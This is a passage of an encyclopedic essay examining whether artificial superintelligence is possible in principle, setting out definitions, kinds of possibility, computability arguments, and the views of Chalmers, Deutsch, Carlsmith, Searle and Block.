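# Whether Superintelligence Is Possible in Principle, and Whether Denying It Is Spiritualism

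## What superintelligence, possibility and spiritualism mean here

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether an artificial one could exist. Many think it is possible in principle. Others disagree, for various reasons. Some hold that the mind is not physical. Some appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic about what formal systems can prove. Some think that nobody can model intelligence mathematically or train a machine to have it, and some suspect that intelligence cannot go far beyond the human level. Some defenders of the possibility accuse those who deny it of spiritualism, meaning belief in something like a soul.

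Much of this disagreement arises because people use "superintelligence", "possible" and "spiritualism" to mean different things, and "possible" causes the most confusion.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than people do and could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Most of the paper concerns how brains might store meanings and memories, since he thought the designer of such a machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

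The word "all" makes Good's test very strict. A machine that beat every human at physics, law and strategy but wrote worse limericks than the best human would fail it. That machine could meet the looser definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which covers anything that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of, so a genetically enhanced brain could qualify, though the dispute over possibility in principle is about artificial systems.

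How far is "far"? Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered a scale. David Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, and his scale has three marks:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

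AI++ is his name for superintelligence. His "AI" is much narrower than the everyday word, which covers any chess program. The closest current term is AGI (artificial general intelligence), an artificial system about as capable as a human across cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than the best humans at everything would be AI+, but not AI++. So an argument that machines can match or slightly exceed people does not by itself show that superintelligence is possible.

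Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a human-level system that runs a thousand times faster, with nothing else changed, is no more intelligent on his scale. Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by performance, which often depends on speed. A mathematician who could do a century of thinking in an afternoon would solve problems that her colleagues never will. A definition by performance may therefore count a very fast copy of a human mind as superintelligent when Chalmers's scale would not.

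All of these are best read as functional definitions. They concern what a system can do, whatever its material and whether or not it feels anything. Chalmers makes this explicit, and measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does so to set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a faithful emulation of a human brain might have no mind and no real intelligence. On a functional definition Searle and Block could be right about that and superintelligence could still be possible. Chalmers's reason for accepting the thinner notion is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. (He also assumes that intelligence is something one can compare between systems at all, which critics dispute.)

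### Four kinds of possibility

Take a trip from London to New York, a distance of roughly 5,600 kilometres.

Something is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. This rules out a trip that takes both less than an hour and more than two hours, but it allows nearly everything else, even very strange trips.

Something is *metaphysically possible* if it is true in some way the world could have been, even under other laws of nature. For example, the actual laws forbid travelling from London to New York in a hundredth of a second, because light needs nearly twice as long. But many philosophers think the laws could have been different in ways that would allow the trip, which would make it metaphysically possible.

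Something can be logically possible but metaphysically impossible, though such cases are unusual. For example, there is no contradiction in saying that you were born to different parents. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives this as an example of something that could not have happened, on the ground that someone with other parents would not be you. The philosopher Saul Kripke made cases like this famous. Another is gold with 78 protons in its nucleus. Only chemistry could reveal that gold has 79, but once chemists know this, it seems that nothing with 78 could have been gold. If that is right, a description can be consistent with logic and with the meanings of its words and still describe something impossible.

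Something is *physically possible*, or possible in principle, if the actual laws of nature permit it, however expensive or difficult it would be. A crossing in under an hour is physically possible, because a spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes.

Something is *practically possible* if people could achieve it with knowledge and resources they could really obtain. This always depends on whose resources count and how long they have. The seven-hour flight is practically possible, since airlines sell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the one-hour flight among the things one cannot do, because nobody has built a plane that fast. That is fair if we mean a traveller this week, but doubtful if we mean an engineer with thirty years and a large budget.

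The same four claims can be made about superintelligence: its description is free of contradiction, it exists in some way the world could have been, the actual laws permit it, and people could build it. Practical possibility implies physical possibility, because nobody can do what the laws forbid. Physical possibility implies metaphysical possibility, because a world with the actual laws is one of the ways the world could have been. The reverse implications do not hold, so the metaphysical claim is the weakest of these three. This ranking is fairly standard. Clarke-Doane's *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility* collects statements to this effect from Kripke, David Lewis, Timothy Williamson and others, including Gideon Rosen's remark that metaphysical possibility is the most inclusive sort of real possibility.

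Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls necessitarians, deny that the laws of nature could have been different. On one version of their view, a property such as mass is what it is because of what it makes objects do. In a world where bodies behaved differently, they would have a different property, which the entry calls "schmass", instead of mass. If necessitarians are right, physical and metaphysical possibility coincide, and a proof that the laws of nature rule out superintelligence would show that it could not have existed under any laws. Their view is controversial, but on any view, if superintelligence is physically possible, it is also metaphysically possible.

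Hardly anyone denies the metaphysical claim about superintelligence. Denying it would require showing that no laws whatever could allow such a system, and the usual objections are only about this world. The mathematician Roger Penrose, for instance, argues that no computational machine can emulate human thinking. As Chalmers points out, Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm captures, and this gives no reason to deny that an artificial system could exploit them too. So Penrose's argument is about what computers can do under the actual laws. Other critics grant that physics permits superintelligence but doubt that people could ever build it. Most current disagreement is of these two kinds, physical and practical.

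"Possible" also has a use that fits none of the four. "It's possible that the train has left" means only that the speaker's evidence doesn't rule it out. Someone who calls superintelligence possible in this sense is describing the limits of their own knowledge and makes no claim about what the laws of nature allow.

### Physicalism, dualism and multiple realizability

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Philosophers often state it more precisely as the claim that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate the mental facts. This means that nobody could have thought or felt differently unless the world had also differed in some physical detail.

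Dualism is the view that minds, or some mental properties, are not physical. In the strong version, which comes from Descartes, something non-physical acts on the brain and changes what people say and do. A weaker version holds that only conscious experience is non-physical, and allows that physical processes in the brain account for all outward behaviour. The difference matters here because only outward performance counts under a functional definition. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but still argues that superintelligence is coming, barring disasters or a decision to prevent it. He doubts the Cartesian version, for which he sees little evidence.

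Multiple realizability is the claim that things with very different physical make-up can have the same mental state or capacity. The usual comparison is with clocks, which can keep time using a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if an octopus can feel pain, then pain is not one particular state of a human brain.

Physicalism does not imply multiple realizability, at least not the kind that extends to silicon. A physicalist can hold that only living nervous tissue can think, much as only certain materials superconduct. An argument from "the mind is physical" to "a machine could have a mind" therefore needs another premise. The most popular one comes from the theory of computation.

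### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time and follows a finite table of instructions. For a given state of the machine and the symbol being read, each instruction specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the head moves right past the strokes, writes one more on the first blank square, and stops.

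Turing also described a *universal* machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. Almost every modern digital computer works this way, with the program stored in memory alongside the data.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The idea of an effective method is older and informal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. School long division is an example. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in the same year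 as Turing, using quite different mathematics. A problem is *computable* if a step-by-step procedure of this kind solves it. Some problems are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can work out, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will eventually stop.

Mathematicians accept the Church-Turing thesis almost universally, although most doubt that anyone could prove it, since "effective method" is not an exact term. The thesis covers much less than people often assume. When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and his thesis is about what such a person can do by rote. It implies nothing about what brains do, or even about what every possible machine does. Searle wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a mistake, because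 whether a computer can simulate physical systems is a separate question that depends on the laws of physics.

### Deutsch's extension to physical systems

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. This is now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. A machine perfectly simulates a system if, under some program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. It operates by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of the machine, depends only on a finite part, and follows a rule that can be written down in full. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true and nothing non-physical affects the brain's behavior, some program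 on some possible computer behaves exactly as that brain does.

Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle if the world obeys classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to put on a tape. Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer, which he argued could satisfy the principle in a quantum world. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine. According to a more modest version of the principle, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, an ordinary Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. This version would probably be enough for brain emulation, since an emulation in Chalmers's sense only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

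Neither version is a truth of logic. Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy and notes that even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add and multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis as an open question. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions but evolves in a way no Turing machine can even approximate, though nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature.

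Deutsch's principle also doesn't limit how much time or memory a simulation may need. Some problems are *intractable*, meaning they are computable, but the time or memory they need grows too fast with the size of the problem for any usable machine. A simulation that took longer than the age of the universe to produce one second of thought would still satisfy the principle. And even a perfect simulation of a human brain would have only human abilities if it ran at ordinary speed.

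### Two senses of spiritualism

In this debate, the accusation of spiritualism refers to the philosophical doctrine that mind or spirit is a reality distinct from matter. Victor Cousin and other nineteenth-century French philosophers used the name *spiritualisme* approvingly for their own views. The doctrine is older than spiritualism in the everyday English sense, the practice of contacting the dead through mediums, which became a popular movement after 1848.

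Spiritualism in this sense includes Descartes's dualism. It does not obviously include the weaker dualism that says a wholly physical brain has some non-physical properties, because that view involves no separate spirit. Whether people who deny that superintelligence is possible are spiritualists depends on why they deny it and which kind of possibility they deny.

| Position | Kind of possibility at issue | Affirms or denies |
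|---|---|---|
| Nothing in principle rules out superintelligence | Physical | Affirms; leaves the practical question open |
| The possibility is true by definition | Logical, with a claim to physical possibility as well | Affirms |
| Human thought is not wholly physical | Physical | Denies, if nobody can build or imitate the non-physical part |
| Gödel's theorem shows that minds do what no computer can | Physical, for computers | Denies; some versions leave room for artificial systems that are not computers |
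| Nobody can model intelligence or train a machine to have it | Practical; in the strongest versions physical, for computers | Denies |
| There is little or no room above the human level | Physical if intelligence itself has a ceiling; practical if only human builders do | Denies superintelligence; may grant AGI |
| Superintelligence is possible in principle but unlikely in fact | Physical and practical | Affirms the physical; doubts the practical, or doubts that anyone will do it |

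## The case that nothing in principle rules it out

In 2010, Chalmers published one of the most careful statements of the case for superintelligence. He argued that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them prevents it. His argument has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (equivalence), this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human (extension), and that will lead to AI far more intelligent than any human (amplification). He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to say which premise they rejected. But when a journal collected 26 responses, Chalmers counted about seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail.

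Possibility in principle is a weaker claim than Chalmers's prediction, so it needs less support. Some objections to his prediction, especially those about dates, don't count against the weaker claim, but others count against it just as much.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is about copying a brain in a machine:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
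3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

An emulation simulates the brain's internal processes, but it only has to match behaviour approximately. An emulation of your brain would have to be about as good as you are at chess, gossip and algebra, but it wouldn't have to make the same remark as you at the same moment.

Chalmers defines a "machine" as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no sign in biology or physics that the brain is an exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected this premise because of Gödel's theorem, and Cartesian dualists also hold that the brain is more than a machine. Chalmers doubts their view but does not regard the matter as entirely settled. He adds that Cartesian dualism would not by itself refute the argument, because people could perhaps emulate the non-physical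 processes too, or create them artificially, though that is far from obvious.

The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain depends on the claims that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysical processes is enough to emulate the machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Penrose both rejected the conclusion, but Dreyfus objected to the idea that brains follow explicit rules for handling symbols. He allowed that a brain might work mechanically at a lower level, for example as a network of simple connected units. Engineers now build most AI systems from artificial networks of roughly this kind.

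The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a different worry, suggesting that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. In his reply, Chalmers guessed that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever structure remained and a third century for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even a much longer delay would not make emulation impossible in principle.

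The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised the related objection that designing a system more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation needs little theory, since one can copy a system without fully understanding how it works.

The remaining claim is that an emulated brain would be AI. This follows almost automatically from a functional definition, even if Searle and Block are right that the emulation might have no mind. Some of Chalmers's critics objected that human intelligence depends on embodiment and culture, which a brain in a box would lack. Chalmers replied that engineers could put the system in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. This would take more computing power, but it raises no new difficulty in principle.

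### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, so can people. Engineers should in principle be able to do it much faster, since they can look ahead, while evolution relies on blind variation and natural selection.

Someone could resist this by saying that a superintelligent being intervened in evolution, or that some non-mechanical process helped it along. They could also accept that evolution was unaided but say that it needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. Chalmers makes these disagreements explicit by restating his premise to say that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

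The objection from luck, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed in their response to Chalmers, is stronger than it looks. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone able to wonder how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had. So our own evolution is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. And even if evolution could produce intelligence without great difficulty, concluding that engineers could too requires a further assumption, which nothing in the history of life directly supports.

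Chalmers was sympathetic to two partial replies, which Shulman and Bostrom themselves discuss. One is the self-indication assumption, the controversial principle that your own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the principle favours that theory. The other reply is that octopuses evolved a fair amount of intelligence separately from us, which is harder to explain away by saying that observers always find themselves on lucky planets. Chalmers still thought the doubts were serious enough that he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

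But these doubts are about how hard intelligence is to produce, and they have little bearing on whether it is possible in principle. If a blind process made human-level intelligence out of ordinary matter, even by a fluke, then the laws of nature permit ordinary matter to have it. The remaining question is whether those laws also permit an artificial system to have it.

If engineers could assemble a copy of a living human brain and body cell by cell, the copy would be an artificial system with the abilities of the original. Nobody knows how to do this. But anyone who says the copy would lack those abilities has to name something that a grown brain has and the assembled brain lacks, although both contain the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement. Because this version of the argument doesn't involve computers, even a physicalist who believes that only living nervous tissue can think should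 accept it.

### The argument from physics

Most people who defend the possibility of superintelligence have computers in mind, and for computers they need more than an assembled brain. The strongest argument available to them has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws.
3. A universal computer can simulate the way any finite physical system changes.

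The third step is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, or its more modest version. It follows that some program on a universal computer would behave as the brain does. This resembles the emulation argument, but it involves no forecast about technology.

Deutsch himself drew this conclusion in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can in principle emulate everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as one likes. In the same essay he said that the field of AGI had made no progress whatever in sixty years. The two claims are compatible, because physics can permit something that programmers have not yet managed to build.

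Deutsch also responded to Searle, who thought that the computer was one more metaphor for the mind, after the steam engine and the telegraph system. Deutsch argued that it isn't a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. Nobody had a reason to think that a steam engine could imitate every other physical object.

The physicist Matthew Fox gives one argument for the third step in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He argues that there is no serious evidence that anything in the universe falls outside quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, because each step of a quantum computation amounts to multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, which a patient person could do with pen and paper. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate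 any physical system, including a brain.

The clerk would need an impractical amount of paper, because a full description of *n* quantum bits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 quantum bits, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever simulate every particle in a brain this way. An emulation that reproduces only approximate patterns of behaviour might need far less detail, but the argument from physics doesn't depend on that.

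The third step is not certain. As Deutsch notes, an experiment couldn't refute his principle directly, because nobody could check infinitely many possible programs to confirm that none of them simulates a given system. But it can be tested indirectly, because if a physical theory that contradicts the principle survives experimental tests, the principle is false.

He describes how such a theory might predict that a device will determine, within a set time, whether any given program eventually halts, which no Turing machine can do for every program. The theory would be wrong if the device indicated that a program would never halt and the program then halted on an ordinary computer. No theory like this has gained acceptance. But the basic postulates of quantum mechanics do not by themselves exclude processes that no Turing machine can compute, and physicists don't yet have an established theory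 that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. So nobody can derive the principle from a complete set of physical laws.

If the brain relies on a process that no Turing machine can compute, ordinary computers might be unable to do what brains do. But Deutsch notes that if a physical system depends on a non-computable function, someone could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers could therefore try to build the same process into a machine. Chalmers gives much the same reply to Penrose. Ruling out all artificial intelligence, and not just intelligent computers, would require explaining why the process can occur in brains but not in anything people make.

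The other steps also have opponents. A Cartesian dualist denies that physical laws settle how the brain changes. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two recent critics of AGI, accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone could write an adequate mathematical model of anything so complex. The argument from physics leaves a real gap here, because its conclusion is only that a suitable program exists, and it provides no method for finding one.

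### Why emulation stops at the human level

Making an emulation more accurate doesn't take it past the human level, because greater accuracy only makes it a closer copy. A perfect emulation of Einstein would only match Einstein. The same goes for the cell-by-cell brain and for the program whose existence follows from the argument from physics. Getting beyond the human level requires a way to improve a system beyond what it copies.

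Chalmers's extension premise is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. He calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. He argues that if there is AI, an extendible method will produce it, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will yield AI more intelligent than any human. The last two claims follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first.

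Some methods of making a human-level intelligence are clearly not extendible. Chalmers gives the example of reproduction, the usual method, since getting better at sex would not make our babies geniuses. But programmers can improve almost any program. If a learning process produced a human-level system, people could probably improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, and the same holds for artificial evolution. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible, but it could help indirectly. Researchers could modify an emulated brain, or experiment on it to learn how thinking works and use what they learned to design a better system.

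According to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, a computer that emulates a brain should surpass any human once it has much more speed and memory than a brain. People already know how to build computers that exceed brains in both respects.

This is a little too quick, because extra speed does not count as extra intelligence on Chalmers's scale. The memory would have to make the difference, and it isn't obvious how to attach memory to an emulated brain so that it thinks better, rather than just giving it the access to information that most people already have through a library. If you define superintelligence by performance, speed matters much more. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. That is a speed-up of about 160 million times, on top of the hundreds of geniuses. He judges that the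 gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse. So speed and numbers alone might come close to superintelligence, even if there were no better way of thinking than ours.

Anyone who denies the extension premise has to put a barrier at or just above the human level. Humans might already be as intelligent as anything can be, more intelligent systems might be possible but hard to reach from systems like us, or builders might be able to match their own intelligence but not exceed it. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible, because each requires the barrier to fall just where humans happen to be. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, but the premise requires only a method that can be extended slightly beyond the best human.

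People can make things with greater abilities than their own, although some say that nothing can make a thing more intelligent than itself. The Notre Dame slides give the example of AlphaZero, a Google program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In a hundred games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero's builders could not play nearly that well. Chess is one narrow task, so the example doesn't prove that people can build something better than themselves at nearly everything. But someone who thinks they can't needs a reason other than a general principle that nothing can surpass its maker.

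### Carlsmith's argument from the brain's constraints

A more direct argument that intelligence can exceed the human level starts with what limits the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Most of it concerns the dangers of advanced AI, and the argument about brains takes up only a few paragraphs near the start.

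Carlsmith points out that the brain is one particular organ with specific constraints. It has a limited number of cells, which have to fit inside a skull, and it runs on the energy a body can supply. Its cells fire at a limited rate, and signals between them travel slowly compared with light. Its memory is limited, its components are unreliable, and information can enter and leave it only so fast.

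Other possible systems need not have these constraints. A supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse, draw its power from the grid, and send signals as light. Programs are far easier to copy and edit than brains, and information moves far more easily between computers than between people. A computer also doesn't tire after a few hours' work, and it doesn't have to contain its own blueprints and repair mechanisms, as living tissue does.

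Carlsmith concludes that systems much better than humans at learning, reasoning, communicating and solving problems are very likely possible. As supporting evidence, he notes that cognitive ability varies among people, and varies much more between species, so it evidently depends on how a brain is built. He also notes that artificial systems already approach or exceed human performance in tasks such as arithmetic, games and image recognition.

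The constraints themselves are hardly controversial, but a critic can question whether loosening them would lead to better thinking. More material does not guarantee more intelligence. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, yet elephants can't match humans at abstract reasoning. Intelligence depends at least as much on how the parts are organised as on how many there are.

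But to block Carlsmith's conclusion, a critic has to make the much stronger claim that no arrangement of more cells, faster signals and larger memory would think much better than the human brain. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because human brains evolved under limits on all three, and natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which probably did not include skill in advanced mathematics such as topology.

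### The case without an intelligence explosion

Neither Carlsmith's argument nor the argument from physics involves machines that design better machines. Carlsmith says he puts less emphasis than some other writers on recursive self-improvement and on a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. Refuting Good's "intelligence explosion" would therefore not show that superintelligence is impossible, though many people first meet the idea through Good and assume that it would.

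In Chalmers's version, the explosion takes AI from slightly above the human level to far above it. The crucial assumption is his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could well be false. If the first machine were 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, no machine would ever be much more than 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

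If the proportionality thesis is false, the route to superintelligence in which each machine designs its successor fails. Humans might still build superintelligence by other means over thousands of years, or they might never build it. Even if they never do, that would not show that the laws of nature rule it out.

A defender can therefore argue as follows. Brains show that matter can have human-level intelligence. If the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds, a computer can have it too. Brains have constraints that other systems need not have, and it would be very surprising if removing them made little difference. So artificial systems far more intelligent than humans are very probably physically possible.

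The case for human-level AI is stronger than the case for superintelligence. If one accepts the physics, the argument that computers could match humans is close to a deduction. The claim that something could go far beyond humans is a judgement about what would be surprising. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He relies on the thought that the space of possible computations is vast and that evolution is unlikely to have come near its limits. That seems right to many people, but critics who accept that the mind is physical and still want to deny superintelligence do best to attack this argument.

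The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't have to be above that level. Bringsjord's argument leaves open that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all at the level of Turing machines, though they differ enormously in intelligence. Fox thinks that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that Turing machines cannot. If he is right, a superintelligence could not work out, for every program, whether it will halt. Humans can't do that either, and a superintelligence could still outperform the best human at every task that humans perform.

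The case that superintelligence is possible doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing, which some critics doubt it is. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing. He grants that these abilities have many dimensions, but points out that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. The definition of superintelligence used here only requires comparing machines with humans on each task. If one possible machine could far exceed the best human at mathematics and another could do so at diplomacy, a system that contained both and passed each problem to the right one would far exceed the best human at both.

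### Recent statements by AI researchers

Prominent AI researchers still endorse this view, though often briefly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a June 2025 speech at the University of Toronto that the brain is "a biological computer", and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* that he relied more on intuition than on technical detail.

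Sutskever's remark is a short version of the emulation argument. He states that the brain is a machine and assumes that a digital computer could imitate that kind of machine, which Penrose denies. The remark also supports only human-level ability, since "the same things" are the things that brains already do.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, asked on the company's podcast whether human intelligence will be the upper limit of what is possible and answered "absolutely not", according to StationLM's notes on the episode, *Google DeepMind*. Taken literally, his answer still allows for a limit not far above the human level. Legg and Sutskever know a great deal about what current methods can do, but they are not neutral observers, because both have spent their careers trying to build advanced AI.

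## Whether the possibility is true by definition

The arguments so far all rely on facts about brains, evolution or physics. Some defenders of the possibility of superintelligence argue that it follows from the meanings of the words alone. They define intelligence as how well a system performs cognitive tasks. Human performance is finite, since even the best mathematician proves only so many theorems in a lifetime. For any finite performance, one can describe a better one. They conclude that "a system that performs far better than any human" describes something coherent.

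The argument needs to assume that human performance falls well short of perfect, not just that it is finite. Human performance at noughts and crosses is finite, but many children already play the game perfectly, so nothing could be far better at it than the best human. Human performance does seem to fall well short of perfect at most tasks that people care about, such as proving theorems or forecasting elections, and a superintelligence only has to excel at virtually all of them.

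With this repair the argument works, but it establishes only that superintelligence is logically possible.

### Why coherence is not enough

Light travels at a finite speed, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so we can describe a spaceship that travels twice as fast. The description is coherent, and we can work out that the ship would reach the Moon in about two-thirds of a second. But according to relativity, no engine could push a ship past the speed of light, because the energy required grows without limit as the ship approaches that speed.

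Like the argument for superintelligence, the argument for the spaceship starts with a finite quantity and describes a larger one. But the spaceship is physically impossible, so an argument of this form can't show that the laws of nature permit superintelligence.

Physicists know of a law against faster-than-light ships, and nobody knows of a law against superintelligence. A defender might reply that the cases therefore differ. They do, but the difference concerns the laws of nature and can't be learned from a definition. The lack of a known law also doesn't show that none exists, since physicists in 1850 knew of no law against faster-than-light ships.

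The definition also leaves open whether anyone could build a superintelligence. The idea of a bridge from Ireland to Canada is coherent too, and probably no law of physics forbids one, but it doesn't follow that anyone could build it.

The definitional argument is still useful because, if it succeeds, a critic can't dismiss superintelligence as a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor, and has to explain what fact about the world prevents it. But the argument's first step, which equates intelligence with performance, is controversial.

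### Searle's and Block's objections

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push Chinese characters under the door, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to push back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he is only matching shapes and understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so it could give all the right answers without understanding anything.

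In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could converse sensibly with any judge for an hour, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence, since it only looks up its replies. On his view, two systems could respond identically to everything that did or could happen to them, and one could still be intelligent while the other was not.

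Nobody could build this machine. Suppose an hour's typed conversation runs to 10,000 characters. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2 to the power of 10,000 sensible conversations of that length. That number has about 3,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

This doesn't damage Block's argument. He was testing a definition of intelligence, and a definition should fit every case we can coherently describe, including physically impossible ones. But showing that superintelligence could really exist takes more than a coherent description.

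*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis. It argues that what matters in his example is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its processes. If that is right, the example does not threaten behavioural definitions.

Chalmers avoids the dispute with his functional definition, which counts only behaviour. The definition doesn't refute Searle and Block, because they and Chalmers are talking about different things.

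A comparison by the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi helps to judge whether the thinner sense of "intelligence" is a cheat. *IA, quo vadis* (Andler and Khamassi 2025) distinguishes a synthetic substance, which has the same composition as the natural one, from an ersatz, which has some of the same useful properties but a different composition. They think the founders of AI research hoped for synthetic intelligence, made of the same stuff as ours, but that researchers settled for an ersatz when they soon set consciousness and understanding aside.

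An ersatz can surpass the original, however. Saccharin is an ersatz sugar, and it is about 300 times as sweet as sugar. If the question is only whether something could be much sweeter than sugar, it doesn't matter that saccharin isn't sugar. Similarly, a functional superintelligence could far exceed us at science or strategy even if its intelligence were ersatz.

Chalmers doesn't think his argument depends on the thin sense of intelligence. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that AI might leave out understanding, he replied that one can equate intelligence with understanding and run the argument again. If people can emulate a brain, they have some reason to expect the emulation to understand things, and if they can improve on it, some reason to expect the result to understand more. Searle would reject the first step, so this version of the argument is more controversial and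 isn't true by definition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

"How well a system performs cognitive tasks" is vague, and a critic could suspect that nobody can make it precise. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter tried to do so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed psychologists' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

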